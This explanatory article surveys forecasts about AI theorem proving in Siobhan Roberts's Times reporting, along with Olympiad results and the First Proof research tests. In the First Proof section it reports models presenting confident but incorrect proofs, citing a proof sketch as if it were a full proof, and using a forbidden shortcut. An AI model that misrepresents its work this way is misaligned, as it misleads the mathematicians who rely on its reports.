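# Mathematicians' forecasts of AI theorem proving in Siobhan Roberts's New York Times reporting

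## The articles and the forecasts quoted in them

Siobhan Roberts is a science journalist who writes about mathematics for The New York Times. Since July 2023 she has covered AI systems that prove theorems, and has asked mathematicians and the people who build such systems where the work is heading. The forecasts she published in 2023 and 2024 differ widely. Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist, expected machines to equal the best human mathematicians by 2026. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, thought computers still had a long way to go before they could do research.

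Her Times articles on AI and mathematics include:

- *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (July 2, 2023), on proof-checking software and on mathematicians' first worries about AI.
- *A.I.'s Latest Challenge: the Math Olympics* (January 17, 2024), on AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for competition geometry.
- *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (July 25, 2024), on two DeepMind systems that solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. Roberts lists it on her website as "Hello, AlphaProof!"
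- *In Seattle, a Convergence of 5,444 Mathematical Minds* (January 28, 2025), a report from the Joint Mathematics Meetings, whose official theme that year was mathematics in the age of AI.
- *These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test* (February 7, 2026), an interview with four of the mathematicians behind First Proof, a trial of AI systems on unpublished research questions.
- *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (June 2, 2026), on the Leiden Declaration, a statement by 16 experts on what AI may do to the discipline.

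### Proofs, the software that checks them, and the Olympiad

A proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true if certain other statements are. For example, we can prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number. An even number is twice some whole number, and twice *a* plus twice *b* is twice (*a* + *b*), so the sum is even. Checking examples could never prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs. Mathematicians call a proven statement a theorem. An open problem is a question that nobody has answered yet.

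Research proofs can run to hundreds of pages. Mathematicians write them in ordinary language mixed with symbols and skip whatever an expert reader can fill in, and other mathematicians referee them before a journal prints them. Refereeing sometimes fails. In 1998 Thomas Hales completed a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which holds that the tightest way to pack equal spheres is the way grocers stack oranges. *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay that Boston Review published in June 2026, recounts that part of the argument was a computer program of more than 100,000 lines, and that the referees gave up after years of trying to verify it.

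Hales's remedy was a formal proof, which is written in a precise computer language so that software can check every step. It starts from accepted axioms, and each later line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of deduction, until the last line states the theorem. Hales began the translation in 2003, and he and his team finished it eleven years later. The checking software is called a proof assistant. The one that appears most often in Roberts's stories is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft. A proof assistant rejects any step it cannot derive, however obvious the step looks to a person, so users nicknamed it the "proof whiner." If it accepts a formal proof, that proof is guaranteed to establish the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what the mathematician had in mind.

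A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including proofs in ordinary language. Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, describes an AI system in a mathematician's terms, as a system of equations whose weights come from training data; today's models have billions or even trillions of these weights. A language model can suggest ideas freely, but it can also produce text that reads like a proof and isn't one. That weakness explains the interest in pairing language models with proof assistants and in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that rewards successful attempts. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, and a proof assistant provides one without a human grader.

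The usual benchmark in the early articles is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for high school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A full solution earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Roberts (2024) reported that 609 students from 108 countries took part in 2024 and won 58 gold, 123 silver and 145 bronze medals. Just over half of the students won a medal, and fewer than one in ten won gold. When an AI company reports a "medal standard," it means that the system's score would have earned a human contestant that medal that year, not that the system received an official award.

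Olympiad organizers already know a solution to every problem they set, and contestants attempt three problems in one sitting. Research mathematicians work on questions whose answers are not yet known, and they also choose the questions and build the theories needed to answer them. Several of the forecasts depend on how much research differs from solving Olympiad problems.

### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

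In 2019, while he was at Google, Szegedy predicted that within ten years a machine would, in Roberts's words, "match or exceed the problem-solving ability" of the world's top mathematicians. In 2022 he moved the date up from 2029 to 2026. Roberts reported both predictions in her July 2023 article, after he had left Google for a Bay Area startup.

Other writers have since repeated the forecast in stronger words. The Boston Review essay describes it as a prediction of a superhuman mathematician by 2029 and doesn't mention the revised date. Fortune (2026) reports that Szegedy warned of a "supermathematician" about half a decade earlier. Anyone scoring the prediction has to choose a version. The one Roberts reported requires only that AI match the best humans at solving problems. A "superhuman mathematician" would have to surpass them and also do the rest of the job, such as deciding which problems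 are worth working on. None of the three accounts specifies which problems a test would include, how many there would be, or whom the AI would be compared with, and Roberts gave a year without a month.

Yuhuai (Tony) Wu is another computer scientist who had worked at Google; Roberts's January 2024 article identifies him as a co-founder of the AI company xAI. In the 2023 article he envisioned an "automated mathematician," a general-purpose research assistant with "the capability of solving a mathematical theorem all by itself." This is closer to a goal than a prediction, because he gave no date and "a mathematical theorem" could mean anything from a homework exercise to a famous result.

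The mathematicians' forecasts were vaguer, though not always less confident. Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician whose experiments with AI were among the first widely publicized collaborations between academics and industry, spoke of profound effects within five years. That forecast is hard to test because people can disagree about what counts as profound. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, told Roberts in 2022 that he wanted his students to realize that their field "is going to change a lot." He was not interested in using AI himself at the time. He later added by email that he did not oppose deliberate use of technology to support human understanding, but that mindfulness about it was essential.

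In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard. David Silver, DeepMind's vice president of reinforcement learning, hoped this was the point at which computers went from proving only very simple things "toward computers being able to prove things that humans can't." His reason was that a reinforcement learning algorithm needs no human teacher, so it can keep learning until it solves the hardest problems that humans can solve, and "maybe even one day go beyond those." His colleague Thomas Hubert pointed to AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that started from nothing and, by playing games and registering who won, rediscovered the accumulated knowledge of chess in less than a day and that of Go in about a week. The team then thought of applying the same method to mathematics.

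The Boston Review essayist objects to a cruder version of this argument, which the essayist says has been circulating among mathematicians: AI conquered Go, Go is a game, mathematics is a game too, therefore AI will conquer mathematics. The essayist writes the argument out in logical symbols and finds it invalid, because it lacks the premise that what holds for one game holds for all. The premise that mathematics is a game is also doubtful. The objection refutes the argument as a deduction but is weaker against Hubert's version, which was a reason to try an experiment. In both Go and formal proof, a machine can recognize success by itself, and whether that similarity is enough is an empirical question.

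Gowers, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, had graded the DeepMind solutions at the lab's request with Joseph Myers, a software developer. He was impressed, and said that in one or two instances the program had significantly surpassed already high expectations. He still saw "quite a long way to go" before computers could do research-level mathematics. But he thought that if DeepMind could solve at least some hard Olympiad problems, it was "a fairly safe bet" that a useful research tool "can't be all that far away." He could also imagine mathematicians having nothing left to do if computers became better, and far faster, at everything mathematicians currently do, but he did not say when or whether he expected that.

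### Who gave a date, and who gave a criterion

A forecast can be scored if it has a date and a criterion clear enough for others to judge it right or wrong. A stated probability also helps, because it distinguishes a confident forecast from a guess. It also matters whether the forecaster builds AI systems, because builders see results before the public does and have an interest in high public expectations.

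| Forecaster | Date | Criterion | Probability | Builds the systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Szegedy, computer scientist | 2029, later 2026 | Match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems | None | Yes |
| Tony Wu, computer scientist | None | Prove a theorem unaided | None | Yes |
| Geordie Williamson, mathematician | Within five years | None ("profound effects") | None | No, but has worked with an AI lab |
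| Akshay Venkatesh, mathematician | None | None (the field will "change a lot") | None | No |
| David Silver, DeepMind researcher | None | Prove things humans cannot | None; a hope | Yes |
| Timothy Gowers, mathematician | None | A useful research tool; research-level mathematics | "Fairly safe bet," for the tool only | No, but graded solutions for DeepMind |

Only Szegedy, a computer scientist, gave both a date and a criterion for what machines would be able to do. Of the three mathematicians, only Williamson named a period, and he applied it to effects on the field, not to a specific machine ability. No one gave a numerical probability, though Gowers came closest with a conditional bet on the tool.

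Some of these statements are very hard to prove wrong because they give no dates. Venkatesh's would be true in almost any future in which mathematics keeps changing. Silver's criterion sounds precise but is hard to apply, because nobody can observe what humans *can't* prove. People can only observe a machine proving something that no human has proved so far, and they then have to decide how many decades of human failure amount to "can't." Gowers predicted that the tool would arrive well before the researcher, and that order can be compared with what happened even without dates.

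AI researchers have put dates on their forecasts since at least the late 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, predicted that computers would match human abilities in mathematics, music, chess and psychotherapy within ten years. Computers reached the chess goal in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but progress toward the others mostly stalled until the 2010s. This record is a reason for caution about forecasts like Szegedy's, but it hardly refutes them, since the technology of 2019 had little in common with that of the 1950s.

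Not everyone building AI was optimistic. At the Seattle meeting in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told mathematicians that "the current state of machine learning is that it sucks." He said machines could not yet reproduce what a cat can do, let alone a mathematician. Roberts also describes LeCun's alternative to language models, a system with a mental model of the world that lets it predict the consequences of its actions. He admitted that some of the mathematical obstacles to building one had no solution in sight, and he gave no date.

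### The dispute over the coverage

Some mathematicians think that reporting of this kind helps the AI industry spread its message. In the Boston Review essay, a number theorist who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration complains that the public keeps hearing that mathematics will be the next domino to fall. The first example given is the headline "A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too," and in the same sentence the number theorist accuses the journals Science and Nature of "repeating industry talking points." The complaint about the Times covers only the headline, and the article itself doesn't fit the complaint well. Roberts gave much of the space to academics, among them Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University, who said that formalizing a proof of her own had left her understanding it far more deeply than before. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin-Madison took nearly the opposite view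 from the headline, telling Roberts that the question was what machines can do for mathematicians, not what they will do *to* them.

The criticism applies more strongly to the AlphaProof article of July 2024. Of the seven people Roberts quoted in it, five worked at DeepMind and the other two were Gowers and Myers, whom the lab had asked to do the grading. The DeepMind researchers spoke of a "massive breakthrough" and a "phase transition," and Roberts quoted no uninvolved mathematician in response. The essayist also complained that reporters rely on mathematical celebrities reacting to company announcements, which describes Gowers's role fairly well. But Roberts did report what the systems failed to solve and how much more time they had than the students.

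Roberts's 2026 articles quote different people. None of the First Proof authors had ties to AI companies. One of them, the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, had told a worried high school student that mathematics was "actually quite 'safe.'" Another, Tamara Kolda, said in the same February interview that AI did not strike her as the colleague or collaborator its promoters describe. In the June article, Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing at Leiden University, objected that OpenAI had published a celebrated proof without disclosing its methods, prompts, training data or computing costs. Smithsonian magazine repeated the criticism and credited it to Roberts's reporting.

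These two articles pleased even Michael Harris, a mathematician who is thoroughly hostile to the AI companies in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. Introducing Kolda's guest post there, he remarked that for once the media had a story about mathematics and AI that the industry had not sponsored. He counted Roberts's February interview among several articles with a markedly different tone. His one complaint, again about a headline, was that an alternative title, "These Mathematicians Are Trying to Educate A.I.," was still circulating online. He blamed an editor for it.

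In June Harris went further, arguing in Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* that much of the press had presented the Leiden Declaration as a cry of fear from a threatened profession. Roberts had instead asked three of its authors whether people might see them as circling the wagons around an outdated trade. Ochigame answered that he worried that a handful of corporations might destroy the institutions that let mathematics flourish, not that any technology would ever make it obsolete. Harris thought this answer should have ended the matter, and he exempted Roberts by name from his attack on journalists. He shares the declaration's aims, so his praise is better evidence that she gave the critics a fair hearing than that her coverage as a whole is balanced.

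## Evidence from the Mathematical Olympiad

Gowers and Silver made their forecasts about research in response to the performance of DeepMind's systems at the 2024 Olympiad. Two years later, AI systems earned full marks at the Olympiad. The methods, the time allowed and the grading all changed over that period, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, the subject of Roberts's January 2024 article, works only on plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two programs that take turns. (Tony Wu, a co-author, told Roberts about an "automated mathematician.") A symbolic engine has a list of geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" and a routine for solving equations about angles, ratios and lengths. It applies these to the given facts, then to whatever it has just deduced, until it proves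 the statement or can deduce nothing more. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point and the engine tries again with that point included. This repeats until the program finds a proof or reaches its limit.

Suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC whose sides AB and AC are equal. The engine applies all its rules without finding a proof. The language model then proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC, which makes the rest of the proof routine. In triangles ABD and ACD, AB equals AC, BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, and the side AD is shared. Triangles whose three sides match also have matching angles, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

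Choosing which point to add is the hard part, because there are infinitely many candidates. Trinh and colleagues had almost no human proofs in a suitable format to train on, so they made their own. They generated nearly a billion random figures, let the engine deduce everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that the conclusion didn't mention and that weren't needed to draw the lines it was about. The language model had to learn from these examples, which made up about 9 million of the 100 million theorems.

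AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the problems in a test set of 30 geometry problems from Olympiads since 2000. The best earlier method, which the Chinese mathematician Wen-Tsün Wu developed in 1978, solved ten. Wu's method turns a figure into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points, and it doesn't produce a proof that a person could read.

In an online discussion among Lean users, including van Doorn and colleagues, on the day of publication, the mathematician Heather Macbeth said she thought AlphaGeometry's score was more like 21 out of 32 than 25 out of 30. She objected to four of the solutions. In 2003 problem 4 and 2004 problem 5, the translated version dropped one direction of an "if and only if." In 2005 problem 5, which asks for a proof that something exists, the translation gave the program the object to use. In 2008 problem 1, the program solved one of two parts and got credit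 for the whole. She also listed five problems that seemed expressible in AlphaGeometry's language but were missing from the test. Adding those would make the total 35, and she didn't explain how she got 32, though the test did count the two halves of one 2002 problem separately. She was still impressed, and concluded that the program would generally solve the easy geometry problem at an Olympiad.

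Joseph Myers, who would grade DeepMind's Olympiad solutions that summer, found another gap. The 2002 problem specifies that an angle is below 120 degrees, and students who didn't use this condition could get at most six of the seven points. AlphaGeometry's language can't express such a condition. Trinh agreed that the comparison with human contestants was imperfect, and regretted that the press had given it more attention than the comparison with other programs.

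Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's 1978 method and found that it solved more than the ten problems first reported. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs, which assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They also matched AlphaGeometry's results by choosing extra points at random instead of with a language model.

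| Method | Solved, of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model, alone | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, original test | 10 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, rerun | 15 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with extra points from human-written rules | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25, or 24 without the faulty proof | Trinh and colleagues; Duan and colleagues |
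| Faster engine with random extra points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Faster engine with points chosen by simple geometric tests | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

The random method benefited from Duan and colleagues' engine, which is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, but it needed no neural network. A fast engine and a steady supply of extra points seem to be enough for these 30 problems, so AlphaGeometry's result was weaker evidence about language models than it looked in January 2024.

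Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that DeepMind's next version solved 84 percent of all Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54 percent for the original. Part of the gain came from a richer language, which could express 88 percent of the problems instead of 66 percent.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

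Geometry makes up at most a third of a typical Olympiad. DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs in Lean, for the other problems. The lab announced AlphaProof's results in July 2024 but did not publish the full method until November 2025, in the Nature paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game. The position is the list of facts established so far and statements still to be proved. A move is a short Lean command that changes the position. For example, to show that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, one good move is to define *p* as the smallest factor of *n*! + 1 other than 1. (The symbol *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*.) The remaining task is to show that *p* is prime and larger than *n*. A neural network proposes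 moves and estimates how many steps are left, and a search program explores the most promising sequences of moves. Each move subtracts one point from the score, which favors short proofs.

The network first learned from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. Because that isn't much data for a system of this kind, the team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but they were still usable as practice problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, Lean checked the attempts, and the successful ones became training material. This is the reinforcement learning that Silver described to Roberts.

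For very hard problems, there was another stage in which a language model and some simpler programs wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including easier cases and generalizations. AlphaProof trained on those variants until it could solve the original.

Roberts reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fully solved four of the six problems in 2024, worth seven points each, for a score of 28. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory but neither of the two in combinatorics. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the threshold for gold was 29 points. One of the algebra problems was the hardest of the year, and only five students solved it.

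The systems and the students worked under different conditions. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand for the systems. This probably didn't affect the score, because in a side experiment DeepMind's automatic translator correctly handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved. Those three problems also required contestants to find an answer before proving it. A separate language model generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof had to eliminate the wrong ones. It quickly disproved 99 percent of the candidates for one problem and 98 percent for another, but only 7 percent for the hardest.

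Gowers and Myers graded the solutions by the Olympiad's rules and gave all four full marks. They had told the lab beforehand that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements, not translate them. Gowers said one non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art."

### Ordinary language in 2025 and full marks in 2026

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points and reaching the gold-medal standard. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) described both systems as general-purpose "reasoning" models. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The software developer Simon Willison noted that both missed problem 6, which was meant to be the hardest. Of the 630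 students, 67 won gold, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*, and five had perfect scores.

Google arranged for the Olympiad to grade its answers, and Dawn quoted the organization's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score and calling the solutions "astonishing in many respects." OpenAI didn't formally enter. It had three former Olympiad medalists check its proofs, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*.

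Even the official grading drew complaints. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators, who mark the students' work, to evaluate AI solutions on the spot. Normally, coordinators follow confidential marking schemes, hear from the team leaders and discuss cases with one another to keep their marks consistent. The coordinator added that there were no formal rules for AI participation.

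Other objections concerned how the models had reached their answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* pointed out that such models often write many solutions and submit the one they rate best, as if several students worked separately and then submitted their best solution as a team. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former Olympiad gold medalist, cautioned that what AI can do depends on how people test it. Despite his praise, Dolinar said that the organization could not verify what methods the models used, how much computing they needed or whether humans had helped.

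These are good reasons not to equate the models with teenage gold medalists, but they matter less for Gowers's question of whether a useful research tool was near. A mathematician won't mind if the tool made a hundred attempts, as long as it picks a correct one and the mathematician can afford it. The missing information about human help is more serious, because a tool that needs an expert's help is different from one that works alone.

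By July 2026 the contest had become too easy for the best models. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), solved all six problems for a perfect 42 points. Huawei's system Celia also scored 42, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Seven of the 666 students got the same score. The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam. Xiaohongshu's model took the test without human intervention, and the company submitted its answers to the organizers for grading. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42.

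### Was speed only a matter of computing power?

In 2024 Silver downplayed the three days his system had taken, telling Roberts that speed was "really just a matter of how much compute power" one was prepared to use. A year later the models finished within the time limit, which seems to confirm his view.

AlphaProof's results support him up to a point. Hubert and colleagues, including Silver, tested it on 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry. It solved 33 percent with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips per problem, and 58 percent with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, including training on variants. If that work could be divided perfectly, about 2,700 chips would complete 500 chip-days of it in 4.5 hours, so a rich enough lab could, in principle, greatly reduce the time needed.

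The gain of 25 percentage points took 360,000 times as much computing. Even with the most computing, AlphaProof solved only 20 percent of the combinatorics problems, against 76 percent in number theory. The two problems it missed in 2024 were in combinatorics, so more chips might not have helped. Hubert and colleagues listed the multi-day running time as a limitation and called for more efficient strategies.

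Google's 2025 result also came from a different method. The company used a version of Gemini, its general language model, that needed neither Lean nor a translator. According to Google's description, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them. Google had trained it with new reinforcement learning on proofs and multi-step problems, and had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints for Olympiad problems. The company had already tried an early natural-language system on the 2024 problems and called the results promising.

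Computing power still mattered. OpenAI's model also explored many lines of reasoning at once, which its researcher Noam Brown said took a great deal of computing, though he did not give the cost. Because both the methods and the amount of computing changed between the two years, nobody outside the labs can tell how much each contributed. Silver was right that the time limit would not be an obstacle for long, but his word "just" was too strong.

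A drawback of the change was that somebody had to read the 2025 proofs to know whether they were right, whereas Lean checks every step of an AlphaProof solution.

### Two forecasts with probabilities

Two AI safety researchers had already put numbers on their forecasts for the Olympiad, which none of the people Roberts quoted in 2023 and 2024 did for theirs. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. The challenge they were betting on also required developers to release the AI publicly beforehand, but Yudkowsky dropped that condition and forecast only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

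Because of the time limits, one more point in 2024 would have given DeepMind a gold-standard score but would not have settled the bet. The 2025 results settled it. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought an AI gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it a higher probability. Christiano proposed to score the bet by comparing the probabilities each had given to the actual outcome, treating Yudkowsky's as exactly 16 percent. Under this rule, Yudkowsky earns one "bit" of credit because his probability was twice Christiano's 8 percent. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92 percent for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84 percent.

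Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He fixed a rule in advance for choosing that problem. It would usually be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The rule picked problem 3 in 2024, which AlphaProof failed to solve, and problem 6 in 2025, which both companies' models missed. On these results, the event he gave 4 percent didn't happen. But AlphaProof did solve problem 6 in 2024, which students found hardest and nearly all failed to solve. Christiano had worried about something like this, because what is hard for people is not always hard for machines.

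He said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent. Silver or bronze would not change his estimate, because he already thought them more likely.

### What contest problems leave out

The Olympiad is a useful test because its problems are new each year, so a model can't just recall the solutions, and because a correct answer without a proof earns few points. Success at the Olympiad also met the condition Gowers had attached to his bet on a research tool.

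Persistence is a sound strategy for contestants because they know that a well-trained teenager can solve each problem in an afternoon, but a researcher may spend months trying to prove a statement that turns out to be false. Hubert and colleagues expect theory building to be a particular challenge for their own system. They write that contest problems draw on a "known fixed library of mathematical concepts," while research requires adding to that library. They leave open how an AI could acquire a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

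A perfect Olympiad score doesn't measure the gap between Olympiad problems and research, and it can't rank the models that share it. After the 2025 results, South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reported that one expert thought AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems. Measuring the gap requires questions from research, and scores on those were lower. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven of ten questions basically right in the second round of First Proof, in 2026.

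## Evidence from tests on unpublished research questions

In early 2026, Martin Hairer reassured a high school student who feared that AI models would "sooner rather than later" make mathematicians useless. Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because, although language models were now good at solving made-up problems, he had seen no plausible example of one producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept." Roberts opened her February 2026 Times article with this exchange. Like most of the mathematicians' earlier forecasts, Hairer's has no date. His reason concerned only what models had done so far, so one convincing counterexample would invalidate it.

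Hairer mentioned the student while telling Roberts about First Proof, an experiment he had just started with Kolda and nine others, including Lauren Williams of Harvard and Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford. It tests whether a model can prove, without help, the small results a mathematician needs while writing a paper, which is a more modest task than coming up with new ideas.

### The design

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions in *First Proof* on February 5. Each came from one author's ongoing, unpublished research. They already had a proof of about five pages or less for every question, and they posted the proofs online, encrypted until February 13. The page limit reflected how much the public AI systems could write in one go. They also avoided questions that called for a picture, because models were notoriously bad at visual reasoning.

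Abouzaid wanted a test independent of the AI companies. He had turned down an invitation to write problems for the industry, which sometimes pays about $5,000 per problem. Daniel Spielman of Yale, another author of the test, complained in Howlett's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026) that nearly all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make them.

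Most of the questions are lemmas, the minor theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. Williams, for example, asked whether there is a random process that jumps among a fixed set of arrangements and, in the long run, visits each one with a frequency given by a known formula. She ruled out the easy solution of writing the formula into the rules for jumping.

The questions had to be unpublished because a language model has trained on much of the internet and can search the rest. If a solution is online, nobody can easily tell whether the model worked it out or found it. The protection wasn't perfect, because the authors had tried out about 20 candidate questions on commercial models. They switched off data sharing, but Google still keeps such chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

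Williams told Roberts that mathematical research has three parts. Mathematicians first come up with a big question that might guide their field. They then develop a framework that breaks it into smaller, more tractable questions. Finally, they answer the smaller questions and prove the answers. First Proof tests only the last part, because it is the easiest to measure. The authors had done the first two parts themselves before any model received a question.

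### The first round

The authors put the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them. The models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

Both successes were close to published work. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem its author had published in 2024. The best answer to question 10 was faster than Kolda's own method, and she then traced its main idea to an existing paper that the models hadn't cited. Kolda's coauthor Andrew Blumberg told Columbia News, in *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), that the models had solved the problems closest to the existing literature, as one would expect.

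In their failed attempts at Williams's question, the models used the shortcut she had excluded or solved a related problem that already had a published answer. Hairer had once posted a short sketch of a proof for question 1 on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as if it were a detailed proof. On question 6, the same model replied that it couldn't answer.

Anyone could attempt the questions in the week before the solutions came out. OpenAI used an unreleased model that was still in training and posted its ten attempts just after the deadline. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six had a high chance of being correct. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim for question 2 and lowered its estimate to at least five. Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system built for mathematics. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle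 to foretell their own future* reported the tallies a month later, after experts had had time to read the proofs.

| Systems | Correct answers, of 10 | Who gave the count |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, in the authors' own tests | 2 | First Proof authors |
| Public models, including outside groups' efforts | 3 | Scientific American |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 6 at first, then at least 5 | OpenAI |
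| Google's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed | Scientific American |
| All systems combined | "Maybe eight" | Daniel Litt, mathematician |
| All systems combined | Six to eight | Lauren Williams, mathematician |

OpenAI's five and Google's six are compatible with a total of eight if both models solved the same three questions, only OpenAI's solved another two, and only Google's solved the remaining three. Williams was surprised that each had solved several the other had missed. The range she gave the Washington Post in June is wide because nobody graded the first round formally. Litt, who works at the University of Toronto and took no part in the project, added that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage." He had expected two or three clearly correct answers from public models, and they managed about that many, while the companies' unreleased systems did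 much better.

People disagree about how much human help those systems had. OpenAI's staff sometimes told the model to retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. They asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts themselves. Michael Harris, introducing Kolda's guest post, called this "strictly against the rules." The rules did forbid mathematical prodding, though the organizers did not try to enforce them. Choosing which strategy to retry takes mathematical judgment, so OpenAI's model got its score of five with some expert guidance. Google's team reported "absolutely no human intervention." Nobody outside the company could check this, but if it is true, human help can't explain most of the gap between six answers and three.

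### The second round, June 2026

First Proof, by now a nonprofit foundation, ran the next test itself, under new rules that Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Participants submitted software that called publicly available models, and the organizers ran it for up to 24 hours without human involvement. Solutions could now rest on human proofs of up to eight pages. Thirty specialists graded the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections so easy that nobody would need to review them. The foundation took unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, and used such donations partly to pay the referees.

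The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt, and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times and has its answers checked and revised. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not enter because they weren't public. The results therefore understate what the best systems of the time could do.

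ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, came first with six correct answers. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) came second, ChatGPT third, and Princeton's last, after technical faults spoiled its run. *ProofCouncil* (2026) credits ChatGPT with correct answers to four of the nine questions that both systems answered, at a cost of about $12 a question, compared with $350 for ProofCouncil. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten questions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that no single system scored 70 percent.

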